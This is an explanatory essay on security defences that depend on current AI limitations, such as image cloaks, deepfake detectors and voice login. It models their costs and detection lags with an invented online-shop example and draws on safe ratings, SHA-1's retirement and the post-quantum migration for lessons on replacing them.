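LightShed did less well in a later test. Pleimling and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on LightShed, used it to clean pictures protected by Mist and then trained a generator on the cleaned pictures. In more than 85% of comparisons, people preferred the output of a generator trained on pictures that had never been protected, so LightShed had left much of the damage in place. When GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model, did the cleaning, people preferred the resulting output to LightShed's in at least 87% of comparisons. The test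 used pictures of cats, had only 21 participants and didn't include Glaze or Nightshade, but it suggests that specialised removal programs may soon be unnecessary.

It may also be hard to build protection that survives. The same researchers modified UnGANable to account for their attack when calculating its changes to portraits, but the attack still succeeded on 83% of them. VINE, a watermarking scheme, resisted better because it hides its signal in a picture's broad features instead of its fine detail, but trimming 0.7% off the picture destroyed the watermark.

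### The case for protection that won't last

The toolmakers acknowledge that their protection may not last. On the Glaze website, they cite the study by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues and warn that a future method could make previously protected art vulnerable. They hope to protect artists until the law catches up. In the ABC News article *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, Shan said that the tools were "far from future-proof", but that the same was true of most digital security. People use firewalls, he said, although there are many ways around them.

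The comparison with firewalls works only for failures that affect the future. A new way through a firewall doesn't make last year's blocked attacks succeed, whereas forgers can use a new removal method on pictures they saved last year. The delay can still help an artist. If nobody can imitate her for two years, she keeps two years of commissions even if forgers succeed later. A person hiding from face recognition gets less from a delay, because what she fears may happen only after it ends.

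*Nightshade* (2023) makes a different argument, based on cost. A company that trains on the open web would have to check millions or billions of pictures for harmful changes. If it finds and excludes the altered pictures, the artist has got what she wanted, because the company no longer trains on her work. So a good detector alone is no threat to her. LightShed matters because it can also clean the pictures, which lets a company train on them.

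The argument for Nightshade is reasonable as long as cleaning a picture takes more effort than finding another one. It doesn't help against a forger who wants to imitate one artist and needs only about 20 pictures, since he can spend several minutes cleaning each. Glaze is supposed to prevent this attack, so the argument doesn't apply to Glaze.

Glaze's website says that neither cropping a picture nor adding noise will break Glaze, but further down the same page lists noisy upscaling as a known attack that had significant results against an earlier version. Artists who read all the warnings won't be badly misled, but those who stop halfway may well decide that it is safe to post a whole portfolio.

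### Detectors that look for one flaw

The people in early deepfakes, videos in which AI replaces or imitates a face, hardly blinked. Generators had learned faces from photographs, and few people publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut. In June 2018 Yuezun Li, Ming-Ching Chang and Siwei Lyu of the University at Albany published a detector that relied on this lack of blinking. Lyu later told Wired that, within weeks of putting a draft of their paper online, the team received anonymous e-mails with links to fakes in which people blinked more normally.

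A subtler cue, the pulse, lasted longer. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and software can measure this in a video even though people can't see it. Several detectors looked for a pulse, on the assumption that a generated face wouldn't have one. In 2025 researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Humboldt University in Berlin showed that high-quality deepfakes can have a realistic heartbeat. It carries over from the real video that controls the fake face's movements, so nobody needs to add it deliberately. The researchers suggested that detectors could instead compare the blood flow in different parts of the face, though that would be another interim defence.

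Such a detector fails silently. When it misses a fake, it reports the video as genuine, just as it does for a real one. It then catches fewer fakes, and its owner may think this means there are fewer to catch. A newsroom may be worse off than with no detector, because an editor who had doubts about a video may publish it after the software has cleared it. People who learned to check for blinking have the same problem, and a software update can't correct what they learned.

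The failure is only partly retroactive, since the detector's correct judgements from 2018 still hold. But the owner needs to recheck every video the detector cleared during the detection lag, and can identify those videos only by finding out when the new fakes began.

### A voice as a password

Some banks let customers use their voice to log in by telephone. The bank stores a numerical summary of the customer's voice and compares each caller's voice with it. This was a sensible interim defence while imitating a particular person took talent or expensive equipment. Early in 2023, services that could copy a voice from a short recording became available to anyone with a web browser.

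In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used one of them to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. His cloned voice failed several times before it worked, and he also had to give his date of birth, which is easy for others to find out. Lloyds replied that voice login was optional and still safer than the usual security questions. A month later, a journalist at Guardian Australia got into his own account with the country's welfare agency, using his customer number and a voice clone made from four minutes of audio.

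One reporter's success doesn't show how often criminals succeed, and a bank can add other checks, such as whether the call comes from the customer's usual telephone. But the defence relied on AI being unable to imitate voices, and that limit had disappeared for every customer at once. Customers can't replace their voices as they would a stolen password, and many have already published recordings of them.

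Regulators have mostly responded with advice. In October 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services suggested that the firms it supervises avoid voice, video and text messages as proof of identity, and use methods that deepfakes can't imitate, such as physical security keys. Since November 2025 its rules have required more than one proof of identity from nearly everyone who logs in to those firms' systems, but a voice may still count as one of them. Banks have been slow to give up voice checks. In July 2025 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told a US Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorise large transfers.

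A bank usually discovers voice fraud when a customer reports missing money, which may be days or weeks later. It can then switch off voice login to stop further thefts by that route. Users of Fawkes and Glaze have no such option for the pictures they have already posted.

| Defence | Gradual or abrupt | Visible or silent | What failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website puzzles | Gradual as the price of a pass falls, abrupt when a new model solves a puzzle type | Partly visible, through junk accounts | Future sign-ups |
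| Fawkes and LowKey | Abrupt, when a company changes its model | Silent | The user's identity, through every picture already copied |
| Glaze | Weak from the start against careful forgers, abrupt against others once removal is easy | Silent unless imitations turn up | The style of all the art that forgers have saved |
| Nightshade | Abrupt, once companies can clean pictures cheaply | Silent | Pictures already copied, for use in later models |
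| Blinking and heartbeat cues | Abrupt, once generators reproduce the cue | Silent, because fakes pass as genuine | Future checks, and those made during the detection lag |
| Voice login | Abrupt, once anyone can clone a voice | Silent until a customer reports a theft | Future logins, and the money and data behind them |

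## Weighing the interim benefit against the loss

A defence that is bound to fail can still be worth buying if it saves more while it works than it costs to set up, run and lose. To check this, the owner has to express the benefit, the useful life and the damage at failure in the same unit, usually money for a business.

Take an online shop that gives every new customer a $10 bonus. Fraudsters open fake accounts to collect it. A clerk catches most of them, but about 4,000 a month get past him, which costs the shop $40,000. The shop could ask each new customer for a short live video of their face and turn away faces it has seen before. That would work as long as AI can't cheaply fake a live video of someone who doesn't exist. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

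The value of such a defence is

V = (b − c)M − C − D(c + x) − L

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| b | Loss prevented each month | $40,000 |
| c | Upkeep each month | $5,000 |
| M | Mean useful life | 12 months |
| C | Set-up cost | $100,000 |
| D | Detection lag | 3 months |
| x | Extra monthly loss from continued reliance after failure | $60,000 |
| L | One-off loss at failure | $50,000 |

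The formula is this reference's own simple model. It isn't a published result, and nobody has tested it against the history of real defences.

V is the average gain compared with never deploying the defence, so each term should count only what would have been different without it. That is why b doesn't appear in the term for the detection lag. Once the video check fails, the shop loses $40,000 a month to fake accounts, but it would have lost that without the check too. The extra damage comes from trusting a check that no longer works. The shop let its clerk go because the video check seemed to make him unnecessary, and the 6,000 fake accounts he used to catch each month now cost it another $60,000 a month. The net upkeep is $5,000 a month, because the video service costs $9,000 and the shop saves the clerk's $4,000 wages.

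Over 12 months the check earns 12 × $35,000 = $420,000. Set-up costs $100,000, the three months before anybody notices the failure cost 3 × $65,000 = $195,000, and cleaning up costs $50,000. That leaves V = $75,000.

If the check lasts only six months, V falls to −$135,000. The shop may be unable to make the check last longer, but it can look for failure more often. If it notices a failure within half a month instead of three, V rises to $27,500. The *break-even life*, the life at which V is zero, falls from 9.9 months to 5.2.

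| Mean useful life | Lag of half a month | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $27,500 | −$135,000 | −$330,000 |
| 12 months | $237,500 | $75,000 | −$120,000 |
| 18 months | $447,500 | $285,000 | $90,000 |

In this example, cutting detection lag by one month is worth $65,000, nearly as much as two more months of useful life. That won't hold for every defence, but it will wherever the owner has dropped other protection. Paying for a control that looks redundant can be the cheapest way to make an interim defence worthwhile. If the shop had kept the clerk, upkeep would be $9,000 a month, x would be zero, and V would rise to $195,000.

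### The spread behind the average

M is an average, and any one defence may fail much sooner or later. If the chance of failure is the same every month and the mean life is 12 months, that chance is about 8% a month, and the probability that the defence fails within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/12). The probability that it fails before the break-even life of 9.9 months is 56%, so the shop would lose money more often than not, even though the purchase makes money on average.

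Half of such defences fail within 8.3 months, and one that fails at that point loses the shop about $54,000. About one in ten lasts more than 27 months and earns over $600,000. These few long-lasting defences make the average positive. A large company with dozens of interim defences can reasonably go by the average, but a small shop buying just one can't. In the worst case, the check fails on its first day and costs the shop $345,000. Cutting the detection lag to half a month also reduces the chance of a loss from 56% to 35%.

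Assuming a constant chance of failure is probably too pessimistic where AI is improving steadily on a task, since it is then easier to foresee when AI will be able to do it. The assumption is more realistic where a new model could suddenly be able to do the task at any time.

The loss that a check prevents also varies from month to month. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes an investment policy that responds to attacks as they happen, because attacks tend to come in bursts. If most of a year's fraud comes in two months, a check that fails just before them has prevented little of that year's loss, even if it worked for many months before.

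### Exposure that builds up and replacements that slip

When failure is retroactive, each month of use adds ℓ to the eventual loss, and the first term becomes (b − c − ℓ)M. An ℓ of only $10,000 a month, with the other numbers unchanged, lowers V from $75,000 to −$45,000 and raises the break-even life to 13.8 months.

Once ℓ exceeds b − c, no useful life is long enough to make the defence worthwhile. At ℓ = $40,000, V is −$405,000 for a 12-month life and −$465,000 for a 24-month one. A longer-lasting defence then does more harm because people entrust more to it before it fails. Image cloaks can have this effect on someone who posts pictures only because the cloak is available, but ℓ is zero for someone who would have posted the same pictures anyway.

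Treating ℓ as the same every month is a simplification. A face-recognition company may need only a few pictures of a person, so the first month of posting can do most of the harm. In that case the loss belongs mainly in L, and stopping after a few months prevents little of the harm.

An interim defence can also delay a better one. Suppose the shop had been planning to pay the bonus only after a customer's third purchase, which would make fake accounts unprofitable however good AI becomes. That change would also stop other kinds of fraud, so each month of delay costs the shop $50,000 even while the video check works. If the video check makes the problem seem less urgent and the change slips by six weeks, the loss cancels the gain of $75,000. If it slips by two months, the shop loses $100,000 and V falls to −$25,000.

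### How much to spend

The formula treats the defence as something the owner either buys or doesn't. Economists have mostly studied a different question, which is how much to spend on security. The standard answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, a firm spends *z* to protect some information, and

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × loss − z

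where v is the chance that an attack succeeds without the extra spending and S(z, v) is the chance that it succeeds with it. The loss is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that anybody attacks. The firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

In one of their examples, the loss is $400,000, an attack is sure to succeed if nothing is spent, and the best amount to spend is $100,000. That halves the chance of a breach and so cuts the expected loss by $200,000. Another $100,000 would reduce the chance only from a half to a third, cutting the expected loss by about $67,000, so it isn't worth spending.

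Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other functions, but according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), others found functions for which it fails. The result also holds only if there are no fixed costs. If the fixed cost is high enough, it is best to spend nothing, and interim defences often have a high set-up cost that the owner must recover quickly.

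A purchase can stay within the 37% ceiling and still lose money. The shop's set-up and 12 months of upkeep cost $160,000, a third of the $480,000 it would otherwise lose to fake accounts in that time. That share is the same whether the shop notices the failure after three months or six, but with a six-month lag it loses $120,000. Gordon and Loeb didn't design their model to cover such delays, since everything in it happens at a single moment.

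Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, added time. They treat security as a stock of software, equipment and skills that loses a share δ of its value each year and ties up money that could earn a return *r*. The owner should add to the stock until another dollar of it prevents only *r* + δ dollars of loss a year. The faster security loses its value, the less of it is worth owning:

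| r + δ per year | Best stock of security, relative to the yearly loss expected without it |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.49 |
| 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.26 |

These figures come from one of Krutilla and colleagues' examples. The researchers took δ to lie between 0.1 and 0.33, because firms replace computer equipment every three to ten years. A defence with a mean life of 12 months loses value at a rate of about 1 a year, three times the top of that range. If the mean life is six months, the rate is about 2 and the best stock in the same example is zero, although the researchers didn't consider rates above 1. Short-lived protection therefore has to be cheap or very effective. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows in advance how fast security software will become obsolete, and that their model leaves out irreversible harm.

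Their stock wears out gradually, whereas an AI limit may end in a day. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) comes closer to modelling a sudden change. It adds up the net benefit period by period and lets it jump when a new technology arrives. That technology helps the defender, so the firm can get the same protection for less money. When an AI limit ends, the net benefit falls instead. The paper is theoretical and offers no data on how large such jumps are.

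In all these models, the attacker doesn't react to what the defender spends. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. The best amount to spend can then jump from nothing to everything as the system's initial vulnerability changes, and it can be as high as the entire potential loss. The researchers find that Gordon and Loeb's model often recommends spending too little. A rational attacker gives up only when the attack is no longer profitable, so a defence that makes fraud somewhat more expensive may prevent none of it. The owner should therefore measure b against attackers who adapt, or b will be too high in every calculation that follows.

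### When waiting pays

The shop could also wait a few months before deciding whether to buy the defence. Financial economists call the right, but not the obligation, to invest later a *real option*. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, explain that this option is worth more when the investment is more uncertain, because the firm may learn something that saves it from a bad purchase.

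Suppose a new AI model is due in a month, with a 50% chance that it can fake live video. If it can, the shop's check will last one month, and if it can't, 23 months. The mean is still 12 months, so buying today still has an average value of $75,000. If the shop waits until the model is out, it buys only if the model can't fake live video. The check then has 22 months left, and the shop gains $425,000. Otherwise it spends nothing. Waiting therefore has an average value of $212,500, which is $137,500 more than buying today.

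Waiting can also be expensive. If the limit will end in 12 months whatever the shop does, a three-month delay leaves nine months of use and turns the $75,000 gain into a $30,000 loss. An option to invest in an interim defence therefore loses value every month, unlike the investment options in much of the literature. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2017), for example, models a firm whose option never expires. Attack losses fluctuate at random, new security controls appear at random times, and the firm chooses when to stop work and install one. The option is worth more when losses are more uncertain or a new control is more likely to appear.

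Waiting makes sense only if a particular piece of news, such as a model release or a test result, will arrive soon. General uncertainty about AI isn't a good reason to wait, because there will be just as much of it next year. Chronopoulos and colleagues also cite work in which a firm does well to adopt a technology now even though a better one is likely to follow. They describe another study in which Herath and Herath recommend buying security in stages and checking how each stage performs, and validate the approach with real data on e-mail and spam. The shop could first try the video check on a tenth of its new customers, to learn the actual value of b while risking less of the set-up cost.

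An older version of the argument is riskier. Gordon and others proposed in 2003 that firms hold back part of their security budget until a breach shows where they need it. Many firms do this, deliberately or not. After the retailer Target discovered a major breach in December 2013, it told investors that it would speed up a planned $100 million move to payment cards with chips. As Chronopoulos and colleagues point out, the strategy assumes that the first incident won't be a catastrophe. It also assumes that the firm will notice the incident, which is false if the failure is silent, and that the harm will be limited to the future, which is false if the failure is retroactive.

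### Whether protection makes people careless

The shop got rid of its clerk because it trusted the video check. The idea that people take more risks when they feel safer is called *risk compensation*. If this is generally true, the benefit of any defence will be smaller than a controlled test suggests. In a stronger version, *risk homeostasis*, people adjust their behaviour until the risk is back at the level they are used to, which would eventually cancel the benefit.

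In a survey of 1,072 people, Jardine (2020) found that users of commercial antivirus software were significantly more likely than others to report a security incident in the past year. He tried to correct for reverse causality, since people may buy antivirus software because they have been attacked. His revised theory is that new security technology can make things worse at first and have little or no effect in the long run. But the result depends on what people remember and report, and antivirus software alerts its users to attacks that other people never notice. A survey can only partly separate these explanations for the result.

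Researchers don't agree that the effect exists. According to *Risk homeostasis in information security*, some safety researchers accept it but say it is hard to predict, while others consider it a fallacy. *Theorising on risk homeostasis in the context of information security behaviour* calls the subject under-explored. On this evidence, it would be wrong to assume that protection always cancels itself out, or to put a standard percentage into the calculation.

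The owner can still work out how much of the benefit could be lost to riskier behaviour before the defence stops being worth buying. The video check breaks even when b is $33,750, so riskier behaviour can cancel about 16% of the benefit. If the detection lag were half a month, b could fall by almost half before V reached zero. The owner should also ask what people will stop doing once the defence is in place. A decision to cancel a manual review is easier to find than a change in how thousands of users behave, because it usually leaves a written record.

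### Losses that are hard to put in a sum

A common objection is that the losses that matter most are too large or too uncertain for this kind of arithmetic. Gordon and Loeb partly agree, saying their model isn't meant for catastrophic losses because it assumes a decision-maker who cares only about the average result. Most people would accept a worse average result to avoid a small chance of ruin.

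Suppose the shop's reliance on the video check adds a small chance of a $100 million disaster. A chance of 1 in 1,333 over the life of the check would cancel the $75,000 gain. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 for an event that has never happened, so the calculation can't justify the purchase.

Doing without the defence may not be safe either. If the catastrophe was already possible and the defence only adds protection, its failure just returns the owner to the earlier risk. The objection is strongest when the defence replaces stronger protection or persuades people to do something they would otherwise avoid, such as putting a dangerous machine online. So the owner should first ask whether the defence creates a way for the catastrophe to happen. If it does, the owner needs a hard barrier between the defence and the catastrophe, however large the average benefit.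 If it doesn't, the catastrophe could happen with or without the defence, and a cautious owner may reasonably spend more than the average benefit to make it less likely.

Ordinary losses are hard to measure too. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues note that nobody can observe the savings from breaches that didn't happen, and *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) notes that security managers often have only a rough idea of which threats are bigger than others. Rough figures may still be enough. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a fictional manufacturer that sorts its data into five levels of value and four levels of vulnerability, then checks whether another $1 million of protection for each group would save more than $1 million. The owner of an interim defence can similarly calculate V for a short, medium and long useful life, as in the table of lives and lags above. If V is positive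 in every cell, better estimates won't change the decision. If V is positive in some cells and negative in others, the table shows which number to investigate.

Some losses have no obvious dollar value, such as a woman's loss of anonymity to a man she is hiding from. It is more honest to leave that value blank and work out how large it would have to be to change the decision than to guess. For the shop's check, it would have to be $75,000, and few people would value the woman's safety at less than that.

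The loss may also fall on people other than the owner. A shop may lose $10 on each fake account it lets in, while fraudsters use those accounts to cheat other customers of far more. In an extension of Gordon and Loeb's model that Krutilla and colleagues describe, once the harm to others exceeds about 1.7 times the firm's own, the most that society should want the firm to spend is more than the firm's entire expected loss. If a tool's users bear the loss when it fails, V may be positive for the toolmaker and negative for the users. Anyone judging the decision from outside should include everybody's losses in x, ℓ and L.

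### Deploying, deploying with a limit, and refusing

An owner can deploy an interim defence with little hesitation if V is positive even with the shortest plausible life and the longest plausible detection lag, failure affects only the future, and the existing controls stay in place. Before signing, the owner should also check that the organisation could afford the worst case, C + D(c + x) + L, and that someone is still working on the replacement.

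When V is positive on average but negative for a short life, it is better to deploy with a limit. One kind of limit is a rule for switching the defence off. Once the owner has spent the set-up cost, it no longer matters to the decision. Keeping the defence for another month is worthwhile only if

b − c − ℓ > h × [D(c + x) + L]

where *h* is the chance that it fails that month. For the shop, with no retroactive loss, this means keeping the check while *h* is below 14%, or one in seven. If a new model pushes the monthly chance above that, the shop should switch the check off and bring back the clerk, even if the check still seems to work. With a detection lag of half a month, the shop could accept a monthly chance of up to 42%.

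An early end date leaves less time to recover the set-up money. If the shop plans to replace the video check after six months, it loses about $31,000 on average, even if the check's mean life is 12 months. To break even, it would need to plan on using the check for just over ten months. A defence meant for short-term use should therefore be cheap to install.

Defenders can also limit how much depends on the defence. The shop can delay the bonus for accounts that look suspicious, and an artist can post small versions of a few pictures instead of a whole portfolio. Such limits matter most when failure is retroactive.

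The owner should refuse a defence if ℓ is at least as large as b − c, since using it for longer can't then make up for its other costs. The owner should also refuse if its failure could cause harm that nobody could repair or survive, unless a hard barrier would prevent that harm. The other grounds for refusal are that V is positive only if the defence has a long useful life that no test supports, or that buying it would delay a lasting defence by more than the gain can cover, which is six weeks for the shop.

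## Testing, replacing and retiring a defence with a limited life

Safe makers and encryption designers have worked for decades with protection that lasts only a limited time. The owner of an interim defence can copy much of what they do, though a defence that relies on an AI limitation usually fails sooner than a steel door or a cipher.

### Protection measured in minutes

The American testing company UL (2009) classifies burglary-resistant safes by which tools they resist and for how long. The classes run from TL-15, for a door that resists tools for 15 minutes, to TXTL-60X6, for a safe that resists tools, torches and explosives on all sides for an hour. In the TL-30X6 test, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, UL's engineers first study the safe's blueprints for weak points. Then they attack each side with drills, saws and cutting wheels for 30 minutes of working time. The safe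 fails if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* requires a safe for small stocks of the most tightly controlled drugs to withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry but 20 man-hours of lock manipulation. An interim defence likewise needs a separate rating for each kind of attacker, because the price of getting past it differs between hired people and AI.

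Schwartau, a security writer, built a general rule on this idea and called it time-based security:

P > D + R

A defence works if the time it holds (P) is longer than the time it takes to detect an attack (D) plus the time it takes to respond (R). ILTA's Peer to Peer (2025), a magazine about legal technology, gives the example of a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police, who need another five to arrive. The vault must therefore hold for more than seven minutes, so one that holds for 15 is enough.

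Schwartau also describes a jewellery shop whose window breaks with one hammer blow. The protection time, P, is then zero, so the robbers have the full detection and response time, D + R, which he puts at 121 seconds. He advises assuming P = 0 for computer networks too, because nobody knows how long their protection will hold against a new attack. A company that needs 10 seconds to detect an intruder and 9 minutes to respond should ask how much damage the intruder could do in 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

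Response is often the slow part. Schwartau notes that notifying the right person can take 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. In February 2014, a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight and landed it in Geneva just after 6 a.m. No Swiss fighter escorted the plane because the Swiss air force didn't operate before 8 a.m.

The rule needs one change before it fits an AI limit. A burglar sets off the alarm when he starts on the vault, so the police can use the minutes he spends drilling, but nothing alerts the owner of a puzzle when a developer starts training a model that will defeat it. If the owner learns of the model only after attackers have got through, P is zero. The online shop with the video check would then lose money during the three months it takes to notice and until it brings back its clerk. If bringing back the clerk takes a month, the shop loses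 another $65,000, the same as for each month it fails to notice. To avoid this, the owner needs a warning before the defence fails, such as a test score that rises while attacks are still too expensive.

### How cryptography retired SHA-1

SHA-1 is a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a message of any length into a short string, in this case 160 bits. Electronic signature software signs this string instead of the whole document. A forger who can make a harmless document and a fraudulent one with the same string (a *collision*) can therefore reuse a signature on the first for the second.

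Most of the dates in SHA-1's history come from the US standards agency NIST. The year the attack became practical, 2017, comes from Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | NIST specifies SHA-1 |
| 2005 | Researchers announce a serious attack, still theoretical |
| 2006 | NIST urges a quick move to SHA-2 for signatures |
| 2011 | NIST deprecates SHA-1 for new signatures |
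| 2013 | NIST disallows it for signatures, with limited exceptions |
| 2015 | NIST publishes SHA-3, a further alternative |
| 2017 | Collisions become practical |
| 2022 | NIST announces an end date for all remaining uses |
| 31 December 2030 | The end date |

Users of SHA-1 had twelve years between the first serious weakness and the public collision. They also had a replacement, because NIST had specified SHA-2 before telling them to switch. Even so, 25 years will have passed between the first serious weakness and the end date for SHA-1. In August 2015, two years after the prohibition, NIST was still telling federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures (NIST, 2022).

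According to NIST's announcement, the government won't buy encryption products that still use SHA-1 after 2030. Makers must have their products revalidated every five years, so each of them will have to decide whether to replace it. People may still need SHA-1 after 2030 to handle information that somebody protected before then, so the specification will stay available for that purpose.

### Recorded messages and Mosca's inequality

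Cryptographers replace keys on a schedule even when nobody doubts the encryption method, because a thief may have copied a key without its owner noticing. If a company changes its key every year, one stolen key opens at most a year of messages. But changing keys doesn't help if the method itself breaks, because someone who has recorded the messages can then open all of them, whichever key the company used for each.

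The mathematician Michele Mosca put this danger into an inequality. An organisation is in trouble if

x + y > z

where x is how many years its information must stay secret, y is how many years it needs to move to a new method, and z is how many years remain until somebody can break the old one.

Suppose an organisation's information must stay secret for 10 years (x), moving to a new encryption method takes 5 years (y), and the old method will be broken in 12 years (z). Because x + y is 15, which is more than z, some messages will become readable while they still need to be secret. A message sent at the end of year 5, just before the old method is retired, must stay secret until year 15, but an eavesdropper who recorded it can read it from year 12. The same problem affects every message sent by the old method after year 2. The latest safe time to start moving is z − x − y years from now, which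 here is −3, so the organisation should have started three years ago.

The same sum works for an interim defence, with months in place of years. A sign-up puzzle has an x of zero, because its failure exposes nothing from the past. If its owner expects the AI limit to last at least 15 months and needs nine to replace the puzzle, the work can wait six months. If another defence with the same estimates protects records that attackers can already copy and that must stay private for two years, x + y is 33 months. That exceeds the 15-month estimate, so the owner is too late. The problem is worse for cloaked photographs of a face, which can identify someone decades later, because nobody can estimate an AI limit that far ahead.

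### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that protect much of today's internet traffic. Nobody has built one, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

On 27 October 2026 NIST finalised its plan for replacing these methods, which include RSA and Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) explains how NIST's dates fit with those in a presidential order of June 2026.

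| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2030 | The most sensitive federal systems use quantum-resistant methods to agree on secret keys |
| 31 December 2031 | The same systems use quantum-resistant signatures |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates the vulnerable public-key methods |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows them |

Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains the terms *deprecated* and *disallowed*. People may still use a deprecated method, but the owner of the data must assess the risk and decide whether to keep using it. No one may use a disallowed method for the stated purpose.

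Key agreement is replaced before signatures, which makes sense because the two fail differently. Someone who breaks the key agreement in 2036 can read conversations they recorded in 2028, whereas a forger who gets a quantum computer in 2036 can sign false documents only from then on.

NIST writes that agencies' deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant standards "leave little margin". MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from a new standard to its full use. NIST published the first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, so at the usual pace the work would end between 2034 and 2044. The Vanguard USA cites an October report in which government auditors found that agencies hadn't prepared properly and in some cases hadn't identified all the vulnerable systems.

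### Designing for replacement

Cryptographers call a system *crypto-agile* if its owner can change the algorithm without rebuilding the rest. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists guidance on crypto-agility, updated in June 2026. The vendor PQShield's *NIST finalizes Cybersecurity Whitepaper 39* summarises it as planned agility, which begins with an inventory of where an organisation uses cryptography.

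The inventory matters because old methods remain in use in places nobody remembers. If every application and device comes with its own encryption, the organisation has to update each one separately, as the company QuSecure points out in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Hardware is even harder to update. In its checklist, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA asks for spare processing power and memory so that equipment can run algorithms that don't exist yet. If owners can't fix a system immediately, the NSA wants them to isolate and monitor it.

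NIST also chooses replacements before it needs them. In 2025 it picked HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, its main quantum-resistant method for agreeing on keys, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*. In the meantime, organisations may run an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. These *hybrids* use more computing power than a single method.

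On 30 November 2026, a month after NIST finished its plan, Anthropic published four papers by an internal research model. One gave people a reason to take the backup seriously, because it describes a quantum attack on *lattices*, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. The attack is impractical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the quantum computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The attack is also much slower than known attacks against keys of the size people use.

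A group of 21 independent cryptographers nevertheless expects somebody to improve the attack soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. They advise continuing the move to the new standards, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems that let owners replace any one scheme quickly. They also want NIST to standardise more varied schemes, even if some are less efficient. ML-KEM and ML-DSA do different jobs but rest on related mathematical problems, so one discovery could weaken both.

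### What carries over to AI limits

The administrative habits of cryptography carry over well to defences that depend on AI limits: a published end date, an inventory, a backup that already works, and a warning stage before the ban. Cryptographers also get a long warning, because they study attacks in the open for years and can compare the number of calculations an attack needs with the power of current computers. Defenders who rely on an AI limit can't count on that warning, because the limit can end with a single model release.

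Cryptographers can also sometimes withdraw a scheme quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed an attack that Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme. The vendor newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours later, although it had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. The designers had known about the attack since June. HAWK was still only a candidate, and public review had caught the flaw before anyone depended on it, so no user had to replace it. Site owners, by contrast, tend to find out that a puzzle is weak after they have installed it.

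Cryptographers can also add a safety margin without inconveniencing users. Each extra bit in an ordinary secret key doubles the work of guessing it, and the user doesn't notice the change. But a site owner who makes a picture puzzle harder for AI usually makes it harder for people too.

Outsiders can also check claims about codes more easily than claims about what AI can do. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, describes an earlier claimed attack on lattices in which reviewers quickly found a fatal mistake. Claims that an AI system can or can't beat some defence rarely get such a review, and the test results depend on the model version, the tools, the budget and the patience of whoever ran the test. A rating for an interim defence should therefore include all of these and a date. The date matters because a puzzle's rating may be out of date within a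 month. A safe's rating ages more slowly, since steel resists a drill about as well this year as last year.

### A written record for each defence

The owner can put the operating procedure on one page. For the shop's video check, with invented figures, it might look like this:

| Entry | The shop's record |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of payments, with a named deputy |
| Assumption | No AI can get a fake live video of a new face past the check for less than $10 |
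| Expiry date | 11 months after launch |
| Retests | Within a week of each major model release, and at least every three months |
| Failure signal | A fake passes a retest, or the clerk finds one among the accepted accounts |
| Replacement | The clerk's manual review within a week, then a bonus paid only after the third purchase |
| Switch-off rule | At once if fakes cost less than $10 each, or when the chance of failure in the coming month passes one in seven |

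The owner should be a person rather than a department, so that someone can make decisions outside working hours. Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* reports that the American order on quantum-resistant encryption gives each federal agency 30 days to name a migration lead, who is responsible for the inventory, planning and coordination with other agencies. The person responsible for the shop's check also needs the authority to switch it off without asking anyone, and shouldn't be the person who gets praise for having bought it.

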